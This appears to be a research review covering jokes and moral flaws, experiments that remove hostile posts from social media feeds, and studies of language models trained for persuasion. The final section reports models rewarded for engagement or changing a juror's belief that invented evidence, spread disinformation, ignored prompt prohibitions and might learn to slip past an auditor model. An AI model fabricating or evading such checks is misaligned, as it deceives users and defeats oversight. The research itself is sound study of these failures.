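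Smuts (2009), in *Do Moral Flaws Enhance Amusement?*, concludes that genuine moral flaws never make anything more amusing and sometimes make it less so. He thinks immoralists mistake outrageous content for a moral flaw, and show only that a flawed joke is funny, not that the flaw makes it funnier. Someone could easily make the first mistake when interpreting McGraw and Warren's experiments, because readers laughed at wrongdoing described in a story, and a story can describe wrongdoing without being morally flawed itself. Sharadin disagrees with Smuts and argues that a joke's immorality can both add to its comic value and subtract from it.

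The best case for the strictest coupling may be the pleasure of transgression. Some people laugh at a joke partly because they think nobody should tell it. Usually the belief is enough, so a harmless joke that seems forbidden would get the same laugh. But if we count only the reactions of people who fully understand the joke and its setting, then only a joke that really was wrong could give this pleasure, because they would see through a harmless one. *In Defense of Immoralism* (Herbert, 2024) argues that an indirect connection between flaw and merit is enough for immoralism as long as it is necessary, and this connection might qualify. The argument would cover few works, though, because the audience has to enjoy the wrongness of the joke itself and not just the misbehavior it describes.

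Moralists face the same demand. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean pointed out that on Carroll's account *American Psycho* fails because readers don't respond as Ellis intended, and that immorality is only one of many possible reasons for that. Hanson shows that the problem affects all the usual arguments. Carroll connects moral value to artistic value through the audience's response, Gaut through merit and Kieran through insight. Requiring a flaw to count simply as a flaw rules out every argument of this kind. But Hanson argues that some properties must affect artistic value directly, or the chain of explanations would never end, and that moral value could be one of them.

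*Immoralism is Obviously True* (Stear, 2022) traces much of the disagreement to two readings of the question. The first is whether moral flaws can make a work better indirectly, by way of something else, and the answer is obviously yes. The second is whether they can do so directly, which is much harder to answer, and neither Kieran's example nor Eaton's shows that they can.

### Rewriting the work without its flaw

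The positions make different claims about what an author would achieve by correcting a moral flaw.

| Position | What removing the flaw does to the work as art |
|---|---|
| Autonomism | Nothing, unless other features change too |
| Moderate moralism | Sometimes improves it, for example by letting readers respond as intended |
| Ethicism | Always improves it in one respect, if the flaw was aesthetically relevant |
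| Immoralism | Sometimes takes away a merit |

These claims are less useful to an editor than they look, because a real rewrite always changes something else. Gaut accepts that for some works every possible moral improvement would make the work worse overall. Suppose an ethicist gave "The Destructors" 10 points for craft and 5 for insight, minus 1 for its attitude, for a total of 14. A rewrite in which the gang spares the house would lose both the insight and the flaw, and score 10. An immoralist might say instead that the flaw added 4 points. Both expect the rewrite to be 4 points worse, so both would advise Greene to leave the story alone.

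Jacobson complains that this makes ethicism almost impossible to refute. He argues that the case against moralism gets stronger as we find more works that moral improvement would make worse, even if Gaut can always describe the loss as a conflict between two aesthetic merits. An editor could reasonably ignore the disagreement and look for a version that keeps the temptation and drops the endorsement.

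### What observation could settle

Carroll's claim about audiences is partly a prediction. Researchers could ask readers of *American Psycho* whether they noticed the satire, and compare those who read the full murders with those who read toned-down versions. They could also play the same recording of the bar joke to several groups, describing the teller to some as fond of the Irish and to others as prejudiced, much as Gorenz varied the supposed author of a joke. If the "prejudiced" teller got fewer laughs, a perceived moral flaw would be reducing amusement. If that teller got more laughs, Smuts would have to explain why, perhaps by arguing that the listeners were enjoying something other than the prejudice.

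Steinert treats the question as causal and offers a psychological account of how moral flaws contribute to amusement. Gaut would say that causes can't settle it. He points out that the Romans may have been wildly amused to watch animals tear slaves apart, but that wouldn't make it funny. To call something funny is to say that it merits amusement, and people argue about that by discussing the joke rather than polling the audience. Hanson suggests looking at how critics judge works, since they often use words such as "humane" and "cruel" as artistic praise or blame. Researchers could study this systematically, but they would learn only that critics treat morality as relevant, and the critics could be wrong.

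Gaut gives some weight to the reactions of suitably qualified observers, so in principle researchers could assemble a panel of them, but they would first have to decide who qualifies. If they exclude everyone who laughs at cruelty, the panel will find cruel jokes unfunny, whereas a panel chosen only for wit may find some of those jokes very funny.

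## Does a social media feed lose its users when hostile posts are removed?

Social media companies count clicks, replies and minutes spent, and rank posts to increase all three. If hostile posts supply much of this engagement, removing them will make people use the platform less, and perhaps make some leave. Researchers have tested removing hostile posts, or something close to it, on Facebook, X, YouTube, Reddit, Nextdoor and a large Indian platform. Their estimates of the effect on use range from a slight gain to a loss of more than a third.

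### Engagement near the limit of what is allowed

In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, claimed that wherever a platform draws the line between allowed and forbidden posts, engagement rises on average as posts get closer to it, even when users say afterwards that they dislike those posts (summarized in Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). If so, a stricter rule won't get rid of the pattern, because other posts will then be nearest the line. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and others therefore also hide or demote some posts that come close to breaking the rules.

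The pattern doesn't show that people engage with these posts because they are offensive. Provocative posts may come from accounts with more followers. A ranking based on engagement also shows a post to more people once a few have replied, which produces more replies. Some users may also have chosen to follow angry accounts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, allowed for that last possibility. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones expressed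 more hostility to the other side (by 0.24). The ranked political tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Overall, people said they wanted to see the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it.

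Something other than hostility may draw people to political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If so, hostility and engagement are linked partly because both are more common in political posts. But the analysis was exploratory, and an experiment that varied the posts themselves reached a different result.

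In that experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), 4,120 people read a set of posts, and some got a more toxic set than others. Those with the more toxic set were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, even though they knew that reading comments took time and earned them nothing. Toxicity can therefore attract clicks by itself, at least in a survey.

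### What engagement leaves out

A click on the comments may express curiosity without any enjoyment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the replies and perhaps joining in. If the platform shows this user more such posts, engagement goes up and the user is worse off. Removing the posts reduces engagement, but part of what the platform loses is time that the user would have preferred to spend differently. (A language model trained to win engagement could exploit the same gap.)

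The researchers tested this by asking participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. Participants seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked reading it. They wanted about the same for a post with swearing as for a milder version. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining than its clean counterpart, and the profane post more entertaining. A toxicity filter that catches both kinds would remove some posts that people are glad to lose and some that they like.

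Platforms could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them (yes, indifferent or no). The ten highest-scoring tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's top ten, and fewer of them attacked a political group. But nearly all of the drop in attacks was in those on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

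A small change to how ties were broken fixed much of this. Many tweets tie on a three-point scale, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they favored the less hostile tweets instead, hostility to the other side fell a great deal, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. Readers were apparently indifferent between many hostile and civil tweets, so civil ones could replace hostile ones with no loss in stated preference. The simulation drew on only twenty tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement, while a platform has thousands.

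Asking users which feed is best can also lead a platform to keep the one that misleads them most. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment, led by Jason Burton, in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Some feeds contained posts that people on the participant's own political side had approved of. These feeds made beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other ranking did, but participants also rated them as more "insightful".

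### How a ranking can push extreme articles upward

The scoring rule can also create some of the link between engagement and harm. To study how this happens, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each visitor saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it.

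The researchers showed 432 people articles in random order and measured three habits. Each place higher in the order made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with extreme views liked or shared 47–50% of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

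Another 1,534 people used lists of articles whose order changed as visitors clicked. In the neutral version, every click earned an article one point of popularity, and everyone saw the same list. In the other version, a like or share earned 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing visitors each had a separate list. A click from someone with extreme views then earns an article about 51 points on average, while a click from someone who likes or shares 35% of the time earns 36. Articles favored by the most extreme visitors therefore rise, and more moderate visitors on the same side click on them partly because they are near the top.

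Compared with the neutral version, people clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. In simulations, personalization increased polarization more than the bonus for likes and shares did, but the experiment tested the two only together. The 100-point bonus is very large, so a real platform's ranking might produce a smaller shift. Still, the result suggests a company could weaken the link between engagement and harm by changing how it scores reactions, without classifying any post as hostile.

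### Hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

The clearest removal experiment is the main study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of them.

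The researchers picked the posts with Detoxify, the program that also rated the YouTube comments under dark jokes. They hid any text that scored above 0.3, a threshold at which roughly three people in ten would call the text toxic. The posts below moved up to fill the gap, usually within half a second. The average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%.

| Platform | Share of items hidden | Time per day | Visits per day |
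|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4.9% | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | no significant change |
| Twitter | 7.2% | no significant change | −1.4 |
| YouTube | 6.3% | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) | −0.9 |

People also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index combining all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. That change is too small for any individual to notice, but a company that earns its money from advertising would notice it.

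No comparison group lost the same number of harmless posts, so part of the drop in time spent could reflect having less to read. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop on Facebook, where the percentage fall in time was almost twice the percentage of items hidden. On YouTube the two percentages were about equal. The researchers also checked whether hiding toxic posts had removed particular subjects, such as politics, and found the mix of topics mostly unchanged.

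Much of the lost time seems to have gone to other websites. The extension also timed visits to 38 related sites where it hid nothing. People with the filter spent 1.8 minutes more per day on those sites, mostly on other social media such as Reddit, and about 2.3 minutes less on the three filtered platforms combined. If we take these estimates at face value, nearly four-fifths of the time people stopped spending on the filtered platforms went to unfiltered sites.

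The posts and comments of people with the filter also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network where people talk to their neighbors under their real names. Grüning and Katsaros analyzed two trials there, each with 100,000 members, half of whom got a filter.

In the first experiment, which began in August 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read the comment by then, so members with the filter saw only 12% fewer offensive comments. In the second experiment, which began in November 2023, the company scored every post and comment as soon as someone wrote it and hid those that scored 0.70 or more for toxicity on Perspective, a widely used Google classifier.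 This cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

Neither filter detectably changed visits, the number of posts, comments or advertisements that people saw, or how much they wrote, including how many offensive posts. Among the 24 further measures, the only detectable change was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments people read in the second trial. The trials were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 standard deviations, less than half the drop in the browser experiment's index.

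Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the first trial's null result was not due to a weak filter, because a much stronger filter gave the same result. That doesn't follow, because the stronger filter removed 95% of a very small amount of offensive content. In the second trial, members without the filter saw about one offensive post for every 1,750 posts they viewed, and one offensive comment for every 400 comments. Over the whole period, the filter kept the average member from seeing about 0.25 offensive posts and comments, compared with about 0.28 comments in the first trial. The trials defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but the second filter hardly removed more than the first.

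The Nextdoor trials show that a platform with few hostile posts can hide them without losing users, but they don't show what would happen if a platform hid one post in twenty, as the extension did on Facebook.

### Replacing the whole ranking with random posts

The largest drop in use was in an experiment that changed much more than the amount of hostility. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which is given the pseudonym TipTop. The platform replaced personalized ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, and Kalra compared them with 6 million users who kept the personalized ranking. Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts (posts hostile to minorities) and spent 35% less time on the platform.

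The 35% shouldn't be attributed to removing hate alone. A random feed also makes it harder to find songs, romance and religious posts, so people had many reasons to leave. The random feed was also only slightly less toxic. People with the usual ranking saw 247 posts in a month, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. People with the random feed saw 212, of which about 14 (6.5%) were toxic. About half of the fall in toxic views therefore came from people seeing fewer posts overall.

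Kalra's comparison between users is more informative. Those who had watched the largest number of toxic posts beforehand saw 49% fewer of them in the random feed and viewed 23% fewer posts overall, compared with 14% fewer for the average user. They also reported spending more time on other apps. Those who had watched the fewest toxic posts saw about three more a month than before, because a random feed gives everyone roughly the same mixture.

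When people with random feeds saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than people with the usual ranking. Some users evidently want toxic posts and will look for them or leave. For these users, the ranking met a preference they already had, and a cleaner feed would be a worse product. But people with strong tastes of any sort lose more from a random feed, so Kalra's experiment can't show how much these users missed toxic posts in particular.

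### Moving hostile posts down or adding better ones

Piccardi and colleagues changed little about the feed except its order. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed a ten-day experiment, using their normal feed for three days and a changed one for seven. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The researchers moved hostile posts so far down one group's feed that people saw 91% fewer of them, and inserted more hostile posts into another group's feed.

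By the end, people shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with unchanged feeds, while those shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025.

Engagement did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it fell. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If those differences were real, they would be drops of 16% and 38%, large enough to matter to a company. The researchers had also asked participants to use X every day, so people who were losing interest had a reason to keep coming back.

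A much longer trial is more useful on this point. For Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 9,386 Americans used an extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. About 2,700 of them kept the platforms' own rankings. The others each got one of five alternatives:

- one moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
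- one did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups
- one replaced political posts with posts that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to find valuable
- one added news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political views

Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of that index, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one, fell by 1.5 degrees. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and if the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach the usual threshold of significance by luck. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes luck a less likely explanation.

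Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

The worse experiences came from two rankings that added posts. Adding news lowered reported experience by 0.068 standard deviations, and adding posts that challenged stereotypes lowered it by 0.064. The ranking that moved hostile posts down had no significant effect on reported experience, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, about as much as adding news did. So people seem to have objected more to the added posts than to having hostile posts moved down. News is often upsetting, and the added posts came from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

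Stray and colleagues infer from the rise on X that not all platforms are on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. X may have had room to improve on both. However, the comparison measures business benefit by time on desktop computers, and time is only part of what X's ranking optimizes for.

### A campaign that raised use by accident

An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform is evidence that a platform's feed is not necessarily as engaging as it could be. The experiment was not about hostile posts, but the claim that removing them must reduce engagement often assumes that the feed is already as engaging as possible.

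*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a company's attempt to discourage late-night use of its platform. The company had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For one week in 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a tenth of its users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

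Luo and colleagues think the ranking had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. Because these people rarely saw any, the system had no sign that they would like them. The reminders supplied that sign, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. If this is right, a ranking could also fail to detect that people who have mostly seen arguments would like civil discussion.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Only 18% of the group ever got a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2% of other users, and the company boosted the videos at most once per person. If the 2.18% is an average over the whole group, those who got a reminder because of the campaign must have increased their total use by about 13% after a single clip. But even a much smaller increase would show that use of the feed had not been at its maximum.

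### Why the results differ

The amount of hostile material explains some of the disagreement. The extension hid about 5% of what Facebook tried to show, while the second Nextdoor filter hid about 0.05% of posts. The filters also differ in strictness. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid anything scoring above 0.3, which includes a lot of swearing and rudeness, and the survey experiment suggests that people enjoy some of that. Nextdoor's threshold of 0.70 did not hide such posts. Nobody has varied the threshold on a single platform, which would directly measure the trade-off between hostility and use and show whether removing the first few hostile posts reduces use only slightly.

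The amount removed can't explain the difference between Facebook and X. The extension hid a larger share of items on Twitter than on Facebook, but time spent fell significantly only on Facebook. In the six-month trial, the same five rankings reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop on X either, so three experiments with different methods have produced no evidence that people spend less time on X when its feed is less hostile. People in the extension experiment did visit Twitter less often, however.

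One possible reason is that X had been ranking posts badly. Milli and colleagues found that people wanted the political tweets it chose less than the latest tweets, so there was room for improvement. Another is that Facebook posts more often come from friends and relatives, so even a rude post gives users news about someone they know.

Some evidence suggests that people miss hostile posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and the researchers compared symptoms of anxiety and depression among 664 people. The symptoms got worse by 0.15 standard deviations in people with the filter, who also felt lonelier. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The damage was greater for people whose feeds came more from personal accounts and less from celebrities and organizations.

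If this is right, toxic posts give people something they value, and the lost engagement is partly a real loss. But the main analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the six-month trial, with far more participants, found no effect on well-being. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through a less hostile feed. Those two trials mostly moved posts or added new ones, whereas this trial made friends' comments disappear, so all three results could be correct. Loneliness doesn't explain the difference between the platforms, because the harm was at least as large among heavy X users as among heavy Facebook users.

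A short experiment could overstate or understate the lasting effect. People may at first miss what they are used to and then adjust, or they may put up with a duller feed for a week and gradually leave over several months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adapt. By that standard, the six-week extension experiment was too short. The six-month trial was long enough, and its losses on Facebook were smaller, but the two used different methods, so length may not be the reason. On Nextdoor, Grüning and Katsaros followed 40,000 members of the second trial for 200 days, and the results were consistent with those from the first 60.

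Most of these experiments also worked only on desktop computers. Participants in the 2022 extension study estimated that they spent 56% of their Facebook time and 61% of their Twitter time on a desktop, and they still saw toxic posts on their phones. The researchers calculate that the extension removed only about 2.8% of what participants saw on Facebook. A filter that also worked on phones would remove more and might change people's use more. People who use social media mainly on desktops may differ from other users.

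None of the experiments gave the people who write posts much reason to change what they write. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everybody, the people who wrote them would get fewer replies and might write something else, which would give the platform more civil posts to choose from. In the 2022 study, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, so the effect could build up as each user's posts reached others. On Nextdoor, though, people kept writing as many offensive posts as before. Grüning and Katsaros suspect this was because the company didn't tell people it had hidden their posts. An earlier study of Facebook found that people became less likely to post similar comments when the company removed a comment and told them, but not when it hid one without telling them.

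In both the 2022 study and Kalra's, people whose feeds had toxic posts removed spent more time on other sites, where such posts were still available. A company that removes hostile posts when its rivals don't therefore risks losing users to them, even if those users would not have given up social media. If every platform had to follow the same rule, users would have fewer hostile feeds to move to, and each company would probably lose less than these experiments suggest.

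## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for the quality alone, and do penalties correct it?

A language model, unlike a social media feed, writes its own posts, so a developer who rewards it for engagement may teach it to write whatever gets the most likes, whether or not it is true. The same problem arises when a developer rewards a model for selling products or winning arguments.

### Training models to win sales, votes and likes

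In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to win people over while staying faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

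El and Zou then fine-tuned the model in two ways, neither of which rewarded honesty. The first trained it on the version that most of the characters preferred. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict what each character would think of the two versions.

In the most striking result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one, rather than the 50% expected of equal models. The second is the relative increase in the share of posts with disinformation, which rose from a low 1.66% to 4.79%.

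For sales and elections, the abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports gains from one training run alongside harms from another. The table shows each gain with the harm from the same run, and all the runs used text feedback. The harm is misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
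|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of these changes are tiny. El and Zou checked each model for misrepresentation three times. For Llama, two of the three readings were the same before and after training (2.54%), and the rise comes mostly from one low reading before training. Qwen's posts encouraged dangerous or illegal behavior more often after training, but the rate rose only from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three more posts in a thousand.

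GPT-4o did the checking, and for disinformation it looked only for numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss an invented quotation.

With the first audience, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by traits such as age, sex and income, not by a biography. The trained models won even more often, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons, so the gains are better established than the harms. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average.

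The falsehoods that GPT-4o detected also can't explain most of the gains. Even if every additional false post by Qwen had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those posts would account for only about 3 of the 7.5 points. Llama's posts got more likes while containing fewer invented numbers.

One set of posts suggests that the audience also liked specific details. Before training, a post about a bombing in Quetta gave no casualty figures. After the simpler training method, the post correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and after text feedback it reported 80. Training may have taught the models that such details win, and they sometimes made them up. If so, a model that copied more real details from the source could keep much of the advantage.

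The audience was simulated, but when 38 people chose between pairs of sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's 56.2% of the time, close to its score in the simulation. El and Zou ran no such test for votes or likes, and they acknowledge that real readers may know enough to penalize a false claim.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

Invented claims are easier to identify in the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues, because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The model playing the prosecutor sees the list, but the juror does not. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argues for conviction and the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

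Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the shift in a stubborn juror's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so both prosecutors ended up leaving the juror almost certain of guilt.

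They also used more than 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per game, on average. Wei and colleagues classed 31 tactics as legitimate and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence, or coerce the juror, for example by dictating what it should believe. Against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

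In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The juror was still at 0.45 after the first round, so the 4B prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub, timed to the minute. Neither was on the list of evidence, and the Old Bailey records in the experiment end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

By the end of training, the prosecutor fabricated something in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with a stubborn one. It also fabricated things when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks it wasn't trained on. But honest tactics such as logical appeals had also been associated with larger shifts in belief, so fabrication was not the only way to earn the reward.

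Some of the fabrication may have been confusion rather than lying. Wei and colleagues took claims that the prosecutors had invented and asked the models whether each was a fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing the inventions, even though the inventions became easier to recognize. They made more mistakes when asked during the trial than in a fresh conversation. A model that can't tell its own inventions from the evidence may not be able to stop inventing when told to.

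### Instructions and clean examples

The first remedy put definitions of all 42 tactics in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

Wei and colleagues then added fine-tuning on 614 games in which the prosecutor had used no misaligned tactics. The reductions grew to 19.2% and 27.2% when the examples came from the model itself, and were 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

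When the models went back to training on belief shift alone, they quickly returned to misaligned tactics, even though the instructions were still in the prompt. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved than the others. In one case, the prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning, promised to avoid them, and then introduced an invented letter. It dated the letter November 1 and said it came a week before an assault that happened on November 3.

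The reward explains why the good behavior wore off. If an invented letter persuades the juror more than anything on the list, training makes invention more likely, even if the prompt forbids it. The examples gave the models a better starting point but did not change which arguments scored highest.

### Subtracting a penalty

The next remedy changed the reward itself. During training, a second language model, the auditor, checked each game for the 11 misaligned tactics, and each one it found reduced the reward by 0.3:

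reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics found.

In an invented example, an honest argument raises the juror's belief by 0.5, and the same argument with a false witness added raises it by 0.7. Without the format score, the honest argument earns 0.5 and the dishonest one earns 0.4 after the 0.3 penalty, so training favors honesty. If the dishonest argument instead raises belief by 0.85, it earns 0.55, and training favors it despite the penalty. The penalty works only when it is larger than the extra belief the false witness produces.

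The penalty also counts each kind of tactic once per game, however often the prosecutor uses it. A prosecutor who has already invented a witness can add a forged letter and a video without losing any more reward.

All the penalized models had the instructions in their prompts, and training lasted 200 steps. The table shows the changes for the 4B and 8B models, with a stubborn juror.

| Training | Misaligned tactics per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
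|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief shift alone | up by more than 25% | +76%, +132% |
| With the penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| With the penalty, after examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

Examples from the model itself made little difference to the final result.

The penalty more than halved the misaligned tactics, but the prosecutors lost much of the persuasiveness they could have gained. If we apply these percentages to the original shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the penalized models in the second row reached about 0.62 and 0.47, which is 27% and 46% below the 0.86 reached when nothing was off limits. This estimate is rough because the instructions may have changed the models' starting points.

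Some of this loss was avoidable. With better examples and the same penalty, the 8B model used fewer misaligned tactics and persuaded the juror more. The first penalized model had therefore missed some effective honest arguments, which Wei and colleagues attribute to limited exploration. Reinforcement learning can only reward arguments that the model produces, and a small model may rarely produce a good honest one until it has been shown some.

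Some of the lost persuasion was also not worth having. Some of the defendants had little evidence against them, and an honest prosecutor should persuade fewer jurors in those cases. Under a reward for belief shift, this restraint counts as failure. Comparing the penalized prosecutor with one that can invent a confession therefore overstates how much worthwhile persuasion is lost by requiring honesty.

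In the stolen-clothes case, the evidence was strong enough without a video. A policeman had found the clothes under a bed, in a room that both men had said did not exist. A prosecutor trained with the penalty and the better examples relied on those facts and brought the juror to 0.82 after two rounds.

The penalty reduced coercion much more than distortion. A prosecutor can drop a sentence such as "I urge you to update your belief" without losing any of its argument, but if it drops an invented confession, it has to find something else to say. The models had trouble recognizing their own inventions, which may also have slowed their learning.

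### Teaching the prosecutor to spot fabrications

Teaching the models to recognize fabrications might help if they were inventing evidence because they were confused. Wei and colleagues added a second training goal, in which the prosecutor had to say whether a claim was true. The claims included the prosecutor's own inventions and real evidence, along with paraphrases of real evidence and copies with one detail changed, which were added so that the model couldn't just learn that false claims tend to be shorter.

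The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per game as before. The penalized models fabricated less but did not get noticeably better at spotting fabrications.

This counts against confusion as the main cause. The reward for belief shift was still in place, and a prosecutor that knows a letter is fake can still gain from presenting it. (The test measured all misaligned tactics together, and learning to spot false evidence gives a model no reason to stop pressuring the juror.)

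### The trusting juror and the auditor

The juror in these experiments was unusually easy to fool because it was told that the prosecutor might hold back some evidence but that any evidence presented was true. A real juror would also hear from the defence, and would probably ask about a surveillance video. Fabrication would be rewarded less if the audience could check the evidence, so these experiments may exaggerate how strongly a reward for persuasion encourages it. They resemble a chatbot talking to a user who never looks anything up more than they resemble a real trial.

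The prosecutor models were also small. One with 14 billion parameters behaved much like the other two, but the leading models are far larger. They know more and might find honest arguments more easily, though they might also fabricate more convincingly.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both juror and auditor, and its audits were used both to set the penalty and to measure the results. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to avoid the tactics the auditor detects while keeping those it misses, in which case the reported improvement would be too large. In a sample of 30 games, human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts. The sample included penalized models, but only from halfway through their training. Results were similar with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror.

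A perfect auditor would still miss some manipulation, because the list of legitimate tactics includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and telling people what they already believe. The prosecutor may also leave out evidence that helps the defendant, so it can mislead the juror with true statements without penalty.

### Penalizing false beliefs instead of tactics

A developer can avoid listing forbidden tactics by penalizing their effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a model that tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has five features, such as a garage, which may be present or absent. Another model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, and the measure of deception is

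belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of the seller's messages.

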